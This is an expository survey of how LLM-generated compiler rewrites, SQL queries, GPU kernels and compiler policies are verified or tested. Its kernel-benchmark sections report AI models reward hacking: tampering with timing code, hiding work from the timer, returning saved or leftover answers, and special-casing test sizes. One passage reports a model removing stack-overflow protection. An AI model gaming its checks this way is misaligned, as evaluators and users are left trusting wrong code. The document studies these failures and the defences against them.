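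A system can also use the fallback for individual decisions. SOL lets a model send a default prediction whenever its confidence is low, and *Predicting, Fast and Slow* (2026) studies how to identify wrong predictions about solid-state drives. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors, the system can ignore low-confidence predictions and use the rest. The fallback also stays in regular use, so developers are more likely to notice when it stops working well.

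## Proving that a rewritten program or query is equivalent

If a learned optimizer writes new code, that code has to be checked before it runs, because switching to a fallback can't repair a wrong answer that someone has already used. In translation validation, the optimizer may produce any code by any method, and a separate tool tries to prove that each rewrite behaves like the original code. If the proof fails, the compiler keeps the original.

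Researchers developed the method in the late 1990s for ordinary compilers, which were too large to verify as a whole. It suits neural networks for the same reason, because each proof covers only one input and its output, so nobody has to understand how the optimizer works.

### Replacing a multiplication with a shift

Moving every binary digit of a number one place to the left doubles it. Processors usually shift faster than they multiply, so a compiler can replace x × 8 with x shifted left by three places. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, write the general rule like this:

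C is a power of two ⊨ x × C ⇒ x << log₂(C)

The part before ⊨ is a precondition, and << means "shift left". Without the precondition the rule would be wrong, since no single shift multiplies by 6.

Overflow makes the rule harder to apply. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 40 × 8 = 320 doesn't fit. LLVM's plain multiplication drops the extra bits and returns 64. The shift also returns 64, and the two agree on every input. But LLVM can also mark an operation "no signed wrap" to assert that the result fits. If it doesn't fit, the result is "poison", a placeholder that the compiler may later replace with any value.

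Testing for equality would therefore be too strict, because the new code is allowed to return something definite where the old code returned poison. LLVM's developers instead require the new code to refine the old code. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the original does on each input:

- If the original does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
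- If the original returns poison, the new code may return poison or any value, but it must not do anything immediately undefined.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value and must not do anything immediately undefined.

Suppose a developer replaces a marked multiplication with a shift and carelessly copies the marker across.

| x | C | Marked multiplication | Marked shift | Unmarked shift |
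|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 8 | poison | poison | 64 |
| 1 | −128 | −128 | poison | −128 |

The rewrite fails in the last row. The 8-bit pattern 10000000 contains a single 1, so it passes a simple test for powers of two, but as a signed number it means −128. Multiplying 1 by −128 gives −128, which fits in 8 bits. Shifting 1 left by seven places turns a positive number into a negative one, which counts as overflow, so the marked shift returns poison, whereas the original multiplication returns an ordinary value. Removing the marker from the shift makes the rule correct.

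Of the 2,048 ways to combine an 8-bit x with a power of two, only this one fails. With 64-bit integers it is one in 2^70, so uniformly random tests would almost certainly miss it. A proof tool writes a logical formula stating that some x and C meet the precondition and violate refinement, and passes it to a solver instead of trying the inputs one at a time. The solver either finds such values, which form a counterexample, or proves that none exist.

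### Why every checker leaves some cases undecided

No tool can decide equivalence for all programs. A program P finishes exactly when a program that runs P and then returns 0 is equivalent to one that returns 0 immediately. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Practical checkers have to leave some pairs of programs undecided or refuse to consider them.

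Alive2, the tool that Fang and colleagues used to check their model's output, handles loops by unrolling them a fixed number of times. If it unrolls a loop four times, it can miss an error that first appears in the fifth iteration. It also proves a rule for only one integer width at a time, and it can time out on long or complicated code. Liao and colleagues found that Alive2 proved 20 of 30 correct rewrites without loops and timed out on the other ten.

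Souper is a superoptimizer, a program that searches for the best possible replacement for a short piece of code. It avoids the difficulty with loops by accepting only loop-free code. It also excludes memory accesses, floating-point numbers and vector instructions, according to *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). For the code it accepts, Souper can find replacements and prove them equivalent automatically, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the code.

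STOKE, a superoptimizer that Stanford researchers introduced in 2013, makes random edits to machine code and may consider millions of versions. Proving each one equivalent to the original would take too long, so STOKE runs tests first and attempts a proof only for promising candidates that pass. When a proof attempt produces a counterexample, STOKE can add it to the tests, which can then catch similar mistakes without another proof attempt.

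A newer response is to have a language model write the proof. Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, uses Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. A single proof can cover every integer width and any number of loop iterations. Trivet generates the routine parts of each proof and leaves gaps for the model to fill. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks.

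Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites in its test set and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The rewrites it proved included the ten on which Alive2 had timed out. However, Trivet's method for loops works only for a restricted class of them, and only 28 rewrites in the test set contained loops.

Nobody has to trust the model that writes these proofs, because Trivet rejects any proof that leaves a gap, relies on a non-standard axiom or changes the statement to be proved. Without such rules, the model could succeed by proving something easier, a form of reward hacking. Engineers still have to trust Lean's kernel and the formal description of what each LLVM instruction does.

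### A narrower language makes the check stronger

Tests can come close to a proof if the optimizer is allowed to write only certain kinds of program. Without that restriction, it could replace a program that always returns 0 with one that returns 0 unless its input is 123,456. If there are a million possible inputs, a test on a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the difference.

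A difference between polynomials can't stay hidden in this way. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree on at most ten inputs, even in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. If the prime is about a million, the probability that a wrong rewrite passes is at most about 1 in 100,000 for one random test and 1 in 10 billion for two independent tests.

*Mirage* (2024) uses an extension of this argument. It describes a superoptimizer for tensor programs, the calculations on large arrays that make up neural networks. These arrays can have millions of elements, which makes equivalence hard to verify. Mirage therefore optimizes only the parts of a program that belong to a class called LAX programs. Random tests over finite fields have a provable error bound for this class, and running more tests makes the chance of error as small as the user wants. The same tests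 provide hardly any guarantee for general programs. The bound applies to exact arithmetic, so rounding on real hardware needs a separate check.

Unlike the restriction to inlining decisions, this restriction allows wrong outputs, but it makes them easy for a checker to detect. An engineer who can't build a checker for every program an optimizer might generate can narrow the range of allowed programs until a good checker is possible.

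### New compiler rules from language models

Peephole optimizations replace a few instructions with better ones. They suit this combination of model and prover because the code is short and often has no loops. LLVM has more than 50,000 lines of hand-written code for them, but users keep finding cases it misses.

LPO, Xu and colleagues' system, extracts short sequences of instructions from code that LLVM has already optimized. A language model proposes a replacement for each sequence. LLVM's optimizer checks the syntax and tidies the proposal, and LPO drops the proposal if it isn't an improvement. Alive2 then tries to prove that the replacement refines the original. LPO sends any syntax error or counterexample to the model, which gets one more attempt.

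One example limits a number to the range from 0 to 255. LLVM's code applied the upper limit, tested separately whether the number was negative, and chose 0 if it was. The better version raises negative numbers to 0 and then applies the upper limit, using three instructions in total instead of four.

LPO found up to 22 of 25 missed optimizations that people had already reported, compared with 15 for Souper and 3 for Minotaur, another superoptimizer. In eleven months of development and occasional testing, it also found 62 new ones. When the paper appeared, LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 of these and fixed another 13, while the other 21 were neither confirmed nor fixed. Souper failed to find 26 of the 41 that were confirmed or fixed. An optimization that is proven correct may still not be worth adding, since every new rule takes some compile time and someone has to maintain it.

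A proof about one instruction sequence also covers very little code. LPO's 2026 successor, LPG, turns such examples into general rules. Take the rewrite

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 ⇒ (x & 94) ⊕ 53

where & keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and ⊕ keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. It looks arbitrary, but 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. The same rewrite therefore works for any constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ in place of 173, 94 and 57, as long as the new constant is (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃.

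In LPG, a language model proposes the general form of an optimization, a verifier checks it, and a performance model estimates whether it saves time. Liao and colleagues report that LPG generalized 90 of 102 real optimizations. It generalized 74 of the 81 that involved only integers, compared with 35 for an earlier tool called Hydra. An LLVM maintainer had written of one optimization, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The researchers posted LPG's version, and a maintainer acknowledged that it was correct and general.

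LPO and LPG don't have to run when a user compiles a program, because once developers add a rule to LLVM, the compiler applies it without a model or a prover. Checking outputs offline in this way gives an optimizer that only chooses among rules more safe actions to choose from. Developers can still make mistakes when they write the rule into the compiler, so the final code needs checking too.

### Choosing SQL rules or writing new SQL

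Database researchers have built systems of both kinds for query rewriting, which allows a more direct comparison. Query rewriting replaces a slow query in SQL, the standard database language, with a faster one that returns the same results. The optimizer then chooses a plan for the new query as usual.

*R-Bot*, by Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024), restricts its language model to selecting and ordering rewrite rules from Apache Calcite, an open-source query engine. The model does this using database manuals and forum answers. One rule removes a grouping column that has the same value in every row. Calcite carries out the rewrite, so correctness depends on Calcite's rules, much as correctness in MLGO depends on LLVM's own inlining code. An earlier system, LLM-R2, also uses a model only to choose rules. Huawei and some of its customers use R-Bot.

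Fixed rules miss some very large gains. *Query Rewriting via Large Language Models* (Liu and Mozafari, 2024) gives the example of a query to find the second-highest salary in a company. The human-written version paired every employee with everyone who earned more, then took the highest salary among the lower-paid employees in the pairs. With a million employees, there can be about 500 billion pairs. A language model's version found the highest salary and then the highest one below it, and ran about 2,000 times as fast.

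Another query combined store and web sales into one table, labelled each row with its source, and later used the labels to separate the rows again. Removing both steps cut the running time from 18 minutes to 2. A person can see that the steps cancel out, but a rule has to recognize every form the pattern might take.

Systems that let a model write new SQL can make such changes, but they have to check the result. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *E3-Rewrite*, trained a model by reinforcement learning and used a three-stage check to decide whether each query earned the reward for equivalence:

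1. QED, a formal equivalence prover, tries to settle the question. Its verdict is final if it is "equivalent" or "not equivalent".
2. If QED returns "unknown", a language model judges whether the queries are equivalent.
3. If the judgement is inconclusive, the system runs both queries on sampled databases and compares the results.

Only the first stage can prove equivalence. In the second, a model makes an informed guess, and the third tests the queries on some data. If the model wrongly judges two queries equivalent, the new query gets the full equivalence reward without running on any data. Training could then favour queries that mislead the model, which is a form of reward hacking.

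*QUITE*, by Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), also starts with a prover, SQLSolver. If SQLSolver returns "unknown", a language model compares the two queries and corrects the new one until it finds them equivalent. If time runs out first, QUITE returns the original query. *ReSequel*, by Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm (2026), relies on sampling alone. It generates several versions of a query, runs them on reduced copies of the database, and discards any whose results differ from the original's. It then picks the fastest query from the remaining versions and the original.

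The table compares these systems on two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and the more complex DSB. The speedups are relative to PostgreSQL running the original queries, and most are calculated from average running times.

| System | What the model produces | Equivalent queries, TPC-H | Equivalent queries, DSB | Speedup, TPC-H | Speedup, DSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R2 | Choice of rules | Follows from the rules | Follows from the rules | 1.2 | 3.6 |
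| R-Bot | Choice of rules | Follows from the rules | Follows from the rules | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| QUITE | New SQL | 100% | 96.8% | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| E3-Rewrite | New SQL | 99.6% | 98.8% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| ReSequel | New SQL | No comparable rate | No comparable rate | 1.1 | 22 |

The first three rows come from Song and colleagues' tests on one machine. The other two come from the systems' own papers, and ReSequel's DSB database was ten times as large as QUITE's, so the speedups aren't directly comparable across all the rows. A few very slow queries also dominate the averages. On TPC-H, QUITE cut the average running time from 69.8 to 25.6 seconds but the median only from 9.6 to 9.3 seconds.

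The equivalence rates are weaker evidence than they look, because both papers measured them by comparing outputs on a database. Two queries are equivalent only if they return the same results on every database the schema allows, including future data. Even by the easier standard, five of QUITE's 156 rewritten DSB queries gave wrong results after passing through its checks, compared with 11 without the checks. A company that runs thousands of different queries would probably find either error rate unacceptable.

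Sampling can miss rare errors, as random tests of the shift rule can. Suppose a rewrite fails to remove duplicates, and only two rows in a large table are duplicates of each other. A random 10% sample contains both rows about 1% of the time, so five independent samples would reveal the error only about 5% of the time. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues reduce this risk by including rare and missing values in their samples, and they acknowledge that sampling provides no formal guarantee.

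Accepting only proved rewrites would avoid these errors but lose most of the gains. When Fathollahzadeh and colleagues gave ReSequel's queries to SQLSolver, it proved 27% of them equivalent on TPC-H, 7–8% on two other benchmarks and none on the remaining five. It returned "unknown" for the rest, mostly because the queries used forms of SQL it doesn't support. It ran for four days on one set of 100 queries without proving any equivalent.

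*Query Rewriting via LLMs*, by Dharwada, Devrani and colleagues (2025), describes LITHE, a system that lets the database administrator decide whether to accept each rewrite. LITHE labels a rewrite "provable" if QED has verified it and "statistical" if it has only been shown to give matching results on sampled databases. An administrator might accept a statistical rewrite for an internal dashboard but require a provable one for payroll. On slow queries from another standard benchmark, LITHE's rewrites ran 18.4 times as fast by geometric mean, compared with 6 times for earlier tools.

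Careful checking is more practical when queries repeat. One of ReSequel's workloads contains 13,646 queries but only 79 templates, which are queries with the values left blank. An expert or a slow prover could spend hours on each template and still save time overall. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues also hope to turn verified rewrites into new rules for individual databases, much as LLVM's developers do with LPO's discoveries. Those rules would need a proof first, because a database would apply them to data that the samples didn't cover.

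## Testing fast code that has not been proved correct

Provers can't verify most of the code that language models now write, so engineers usually test it instead. Researchers have studied such testing most closely for GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads each compute part of the result. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. AI models do most of their arithmetic in GPU kernels, and good ones are hard to write. Fast kernels for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared about five years after the design itself.

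### How KernelBench judges a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 250 tasks, each a short program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations, and 50 are complete networks. The model writes a replacement for each program and may use any technique. A test harness then runs the original and the replacement on the same five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also runs each version 100 times and divides the original's average time by the replacement's to get the speedup.

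The outputs only have to match within a tolerance, because computers round fractional numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among its threads, so it adds the numbers in a different order from the original. A harness that required exact equality would reject many correct kernels.

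In early 2025, five test inputs per kernel seemed to be enough. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty passed every test, 23 gave a wrong output every time, and 27 crashed or failed to compile, so none passed some tests and failed others. Ordinary bugs in this kind of code, such as reading the wrong element of an array, tend to make the output wrong for every input.

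### What passing a test shows

Suppose a kernel fails on a fraction f of the inputs that the harness might draw. It passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the largest failure rate that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

f ≈ 3/n

A kernel that passes 100 tests therefore probably fails on less than about 3% of such inputs, and one that passes 3,000 on less than 0.1%. The formula is too rough for very small n, but an exact calculation shows that passing five tests can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. The bound covers only inputs like the tested ones, so if every test input is positive, it doesn't cover negative inputs.

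Searching through many candidates makes a false pass more likely. If each wrong candidate passes with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N wrong candidates passes is:

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

With e = 0.001, this is about 10% for 100 wrong candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

Choosing the fastest candidate makes the problem worse, because code that skips part of the work is usually fast. Suppose the search also produces 1,000 correct kernels. On average, only about one accepted kernel in 1,000 is wrong. But if wrong kernels that pass are always faster than the correct ones, the search chooses a wrong kernel 63% of the time.

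The formula also treats e as fixed, but optimization tends to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a fast kernel that wrongly passes earns a high reward, so training makes similar kernels more common. A coding agent that can see its scores may also keep building on a kernel that scored well for the wrong reason. If e rises to 0.01, 100 wrong candidates are enough for a 63% chance of a false pass.

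*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) caught 13 shortcut submissions when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five. The models also sampled their answers more randomly when they had five attempts, which may explain part of the increase.

### Shortcuts that researchers have caught

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) of NVIDIA ran coding agents on 235 kernel tasks taken from recent AI models. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common kinds were:

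| Shortcut | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task calls for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the code that measures time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't count it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a saved answer instead of computing it again | 67 | 1.6% |

These figures include only the shortcuts that the checks detected, so the true rate may be higher. Lower precision is the hardest kind to classify, because some tasks don't need full precision. Lin and colleagues allow it if the output has the right format and stays within a tight tolerance.

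Another shortcut produces the right answer but no useful kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that appeared during reinforcement learning. In several of them, the submission called the existing library to do the computation and included a custom kernel that did nothing or never ran. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *MusaCoder* and penalize such library calls during training.

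Models can also exploit what they know about the test inputs. Most KernelBench inputs are between 0 and 1, and the prompt includes the function that generates them. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup. The kernel took this shortcut only for arrays of the exact size used in the test and computed ReLU correctly for all others, so testing other sizes would not have exposed it.

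Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore tested kernels on four versions of each input: the original, one three times as large, one a hundredth as large and one with the signs reversed. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the original test but failed a new one. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical mistakes, such as a kernel that calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough only for the original inputs.

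After this change and a correction to the speed comparison, 453 kernels still passed every test and beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the kernels' code and agreed that six were hacks. The researchers then checked the six by hand and cleared two. Those two worked only for the sizes stated in the task, but writing GPU code for one size is normal practice and often makes it faster.

They classed the other four as genuine hacks. One kernel multiplied each number by the wrong entry in a list of random signs. The task's only output was an average over about a billion numbers, so the mistake hardly changed the result. It may have been unintentional, but a user would still get wrong answers.

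Another of the four arguably doesn't belong on the list. It computes a running product and stops when the product reaches zero, with the rest of the output already set to zero. Any finite number times zero is zero, so the shortcut gives the right answer unless the input contains infinities or invalid numbers.

Even so, more than four of the kernels were probably wrong. Another 42 were flagged by only one of the two reviewing models. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, eight of these contained incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. Most of the other 34 differed from the original only on unusual inputs, and whether that makes them wrong is debatable.

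### When zero is close enough

A test that tolerates small errors can accept an answer that is entirely wrong. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) studies KernelBench's first 60 single-operation tasks. One is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row in this task has 393,216 entries, so the average correct output is about 0.0000025. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench accepts errors of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average correct output, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

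All-zero outputs passed on four of the 60 tasks at 16-bit precision and on two at 32-bit precision. Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels in their own results that had passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 rather than 1. It scored a speedup of 1.74, and they considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. They investigated it only because such a speedup was physically impossible. Neither kernel came from a search or from training on the score.

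The four kinds of input in KernelBench-Verified wouldn't solve this problem. A softmax row adds up to 1 however large or small the inputs are, and with these inputs every entry stays far below the tolerance.

A stricter tolerance also has drawbacks. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, not because any kernel had become faster but because the stricter test had mostly removed slow kernels that compute long sums. Rounding errors build up in such sums even when the code is correct.

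Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the error with the size of the correct output. They also measure how much of the output the kernel wrote and check known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

### Why the code can reach its own checker

The ReLU and softmax kernels passed because of gaps in the tests. To alter the timer, however, a candidate needs access to the harness itself. Candidates have that access in KernelBench because the harness loads and runs them in the same process as its own code. A process is a running program with its own memory, and code inside it can generally read or change anything in that memory, including the functions that measure time.

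A candidate may also have access to the correct answer, because the harness runs the original program first and that program's output can remain in the GPU's memory. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) cites earlier work in which candidates passed by returning this leftover memory without computing the whole answer. Its own harness keeps the memory containing the correct output allocated until the comparison is finished, so the candidate can't be given that memory.

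A model that is allowed to write any code can write code that interferes with the checker, for example by changing a timer or copying the expected answer. Engineers therefore have to protect the measurement before they can trust any score. MLGO's inlining model only returns a 0 or a 1, so it can't interfere with the measurement, although it can still exploit a badly chosen metric.

### What repaired harnesses do and still miss

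Lin and colleagues' harness runs each candidate in a separate process and computes the correct outputs elsewhere. It checks that the timing functions are unchanged, repeats the correctness test with new random inputs, and gives the candidate fresh copies of the data for every timed run. A language model also reads the source code. People review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still turn up.

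Some of these defences restrict the action space. The harness bans programs from running several queues of GPU work at once, because a candidate program can use an extra queue to run work that the timer doesn't measure. The ban also slows some legitimate kernels that would use extra queues to save time. Lin and colleagues accept this because extra queues usually bring little benefit for the large kernels they care about.

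KernelGenBench includes a test for kernels that do no real work. The test replaces the generated kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, something else must have produced it. This catches hidden library calls, but not a kernel that computes wrong results.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) places kernels inside a complete AI system and measures how quickly the system produces text. Work that a kernel hides from a local timer then either delays the text or corrupts it. *CANN Bench* (2026) describes its defences only in general terms, which makes them harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to assess.

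Hidden tests and isolation don't remove the need to look for bugs. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, including some of the strongest available in November 2026, on 30 tasks. The agents worked in a sandbox and never saw the tests. One language model then searched the passing solutions for possible bugs, and a separate agent ran the code to reproduce them. The researchers then rejected 28 solutions that had passed every test.

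Engineers can also compare a kernel's running time with a hardware limit, the shortest possible time estimated from the amount of arithmetic and data involved and the speed of the GPU. Lin and colleagues treat any kernel that beats this limit as a reason to investigate. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues found 103 solutions that beat their estimated limits without changing the algorithm and still passed the checks. These solutions used faster, less precise arithmetic, often with corrections to recover the accuracy, or moved less data to and from memory. The limits can also be wrong. Researchers had to revise nine of the 30, even though two language models had agreed on the limit for each task.

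Harnesses can also reject good code. At one point, Agarwal and colleagues' checker gave the original and the replacement different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared wrong. The team found four of its ten measurement errors by running a hand-written kernel that it already knew was good.

### How the claimed speedups changed

The largest correction in KernelBench-Verified mainly concerned how speed was compared, not wrong outputs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting, but KernelBench left it off when timing the original programs. A replacement could therefore look fast just by turning on TF32.

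With TF32 on and the extra input tests added, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. For sequences of operations, the fairer comparison with TF32 on cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The tests mattered more for single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer comparison then reduced it to 0.90.

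Despite these results, models may still be able to write fast kernels. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 achieved an average speedup of 1.63 on sequences of operations. It also couldn't test and revise its code. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' study, agents could do so with no limit on time or cost, and Gemini 4 Neon's passing solutions ran on average at twice the speed of the estimated hardware limit.

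A real speedup in individual kernels may also produce a smaller speedup in the whole model. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that 22 of GPT-5.6's kernels were faster than PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.235×. They estimate that such kernels would make language models only about 1–2.5% faster overall, because these models spend most of their running time in kernels that experts have already optimized. For one recommendation system, they estimate 8.6%.

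### Assembly code accepted on tests alone

Tests are also the only check on the assembly-writing model that Fang and colleagues describe. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained this 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on short programs from coding contests. The reward was zero if the model's assembly code failed any test, and otherwise equalled its speedup over GCC's -O3 output.

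On 200 programs that the model hadn't trained on, 95.0% of its outputs passed all the tests, and the average speedup was 1.46. Outputs that failed or ran slower counted as a speedup of 1, since a user could fall back on GCC's version. When the model made eight attempts at each program and the researchers kept the fastest one that passed, the average rose to 1.93. Choosing from eight attempts also gives a wrong program more chances to pass the tests.

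Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly can't handle the loops and branches in these programs. Each program had about nine tests. If these were random, a program that fails on 28% of inputs would still pass all nine about 5% of the time. The tests are better than this suggests, because together they run 96% of the lines and take 87% of the branches, and the model never saw them. But a line that works for one value may fail for another, so nobody knows how many of the passing programs are fully correct.

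Tests of a program's output can also miss the loss of a safety feature. Compilers often add a check that stops the program if data has overflowed its allotted space and may have overwritten a function's return address. Attackers use such overflows to take control of programs. Wei and colleagues examined code optimized by another model, Claude Opus 4, and found that it had removed this check in about a quarter of the altered programs that passed every test.

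Removing the check saves a few instructions and doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs. Even assembly proved to match the C program could lack the check, because C leaves such overflows undefined. The prompt specified only "highly optimized" code and didn't mention security. An engineer could easily add a rule that rejects programs without the check, but would first have to know that models remove it.

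## Language models that write a policy inside a fixed interface

Some engineers have a language model write only the code that makes a policy's decisions, while trusted code carries them out. This gives the model more freedom than choosing from a list, but less than rewriting whole programs. The finished policy runs without a neural network, and developers can read it.

### Writing an inlining policy in C++

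Google's Magellan project has a language model write compiler decision rules in C++, whereas MLGO gave LLVM's inlining decisions to a neural network. Magellan is built on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improves programs by evolutionary search (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, *Magellan*, 2026). A language model writes variants of a program, an evaluation script scores them, and the better variants become starting points for the next round. Two comments in the source file mark the edit region, the part the model may change.

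Each round has up to four stages:

1. The model writes a new policy in the edit region. It leaves numerical constants, such as size thresholds, as adjustable settings.
2. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new policy, compiles a large application with it, and measures the result.
3. An autotuner, which is a conventional search program, tries other values for the settings while the policy's logic stays the same.
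4. Magellan returns the best score and the logs to AlphaEvolve, which selects promising policies and generates new variants.

Magellan can score candidates with a faster approximation, as projects that rely on simulators do, but for inlining Chen and colleagues measured real builds.

### The price of a narrower interface

Chen and colleagues compared two interfaces. In the first, the model could only combine 38 numbers that LLVM already calculates for neural networks, such as the number of places that use a function. In the second, it received the call site and could use any LLVM API to examine the surrounding code. Both searches started from a policy that never inlines and ran for a day and a half on an internal search application.

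With the 38 numbers, the search beat LLVM's own heuristic within a few dozen iterations and then levelled off at a 4.27% reduction in size. With the wider interface, it started further behind because the model had to choose what to measure, but it reached 5.23%. The reduction was about one percentage point, or nearly a fifth, smaller with the narrower interface. Chen and colleagues report one result for each interface, so chance may explain part of the gap.

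The wider interface also led to more failures. Over 65% of the candidates were invalid when the model wrote both the logic and the constants. When the autotuner tried ten sets of constants for each policy, the invalid share fell to 13%, and the search achieved a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours.

Much of that drop may come from how the candidates are counted. Suppose 65 out of 100 policies fail, and the autotuner tries ten versions of each of the other 35. That makes 350 valid candidates and 65 invalid ones, an invalid rate of 16%, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. Autotuning still saves time, because trying a new constant doesn't require rebuilding the compiler.

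The best policy also worked well on other code. It reduced the size of four monthly snapshots of the application by 5.75–5.95%, slightly more than the neural network that Google currently uses. Across more than ten other production programs, it reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the network. Google had trained that network about two years earlier, so a newly trained one might do better.

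Inlining for speed was again harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a policy that made the Clang compiler 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic did. Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, had not beaten the heuristic after about a week. When it started from the older model's best policy, it produced one that made Clang 0.61% faster.

The published policy for size has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's heuristic, which has to handle speed as well. Code this short is easy to review, and a review turns up at least one mistake. The policy subtracts penalties from a threshold and then takes the larger of the result and zero, apparently to keep the threshold from going negative. But the threshold is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so subtracting 5 from 3 would wrap around to about 4 billion, and the policy would then inline almost anything. The published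 constants seem to prevent this for ordinary calls, but a later change to them might allow it.

### Is the compiled program always correct?

Chen and colleagues state that, for any policy that integrates successfully, "the compiler's output is always correct", because LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it runs the policy. A similar argument applies to MLGO because its neural network only returns a 0 or a 1. Magellan's policy also returns a yes-or-no answer, but it is C++ code running inside the compiler, so it can do much more than return that answer.

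The published design does not appear to stop that code from altering the program being compiled. This is an inference from the code in the paper, and Chen and colleagues report no such failure. The policy receives the call site through a reference that permits changes, which gives it access to the whole compilation unit. It could call an LLVM function that replaces an argument or deletes an instruction, then return "do not inline". The legality check would not catch this, because it runs earlier and only determines whether the call can safely be inlined. If the edit deleted code, the policy would get a better size score unless a separate test of the compiled application exposed the damage.

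The position of the legality check also matters. In the published speed policy, the check is outside the edit region, just before the call to the model's code. In the size policy, the edit region contains the entire function that the compiler calls for advice, and that function has no equivalent check. Chen and colleagues say that existing LLVM code checks legality first, so for the size policy this would have to happen outside that function. If it doesn't, the policy could recommend inlining a function that the compiler can't safely copy.

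Both published policies only read the program, so they don't have the first problem. For other policies, the claim should be that the output is correct if the policy changes nothing and the inlining mechanism has no bugs. Engineers could enforce the first condition by comparing the program before and after each call, or by running the policy in a separate process that receives a copy of the program and returns one bit. A read-only reference would prevent accidental edits, but C++ code can override it. Supplying only the 38 numbers also makes accidents less likely, but C++ code can still write to other memory in the same process.

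### Code that Linux checks before running

Linux sets stricter limits on what policy code can do. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the running kernel, but a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program first. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input.

The first pass checks the program's structure. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), it rejects programs that contain instructions that can never run, loops without a limit, or jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs of more than a million instructions, or more than 4,096 for users without special privileges.

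The second pass simulates the program along its possible paths and tracks what each register might contain. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page gives the example of a program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet. The program must first check that the packet is at least 14 bytes long. The verifier allows the read on the path where that check succeeds, and rejects the program if the check is missing. It also rejects programs that read a register before writing to it, or that add two memory addresses and use the sum as an address.

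Because no tool can decide for every program whether it will finish, the verifier accepts only programs that it can analyse. Early versions banned loops. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier now allows a loop if the number of iterations has a known limit, or if the loop steps through items using a kernel function that is guaranteed to run out of them.

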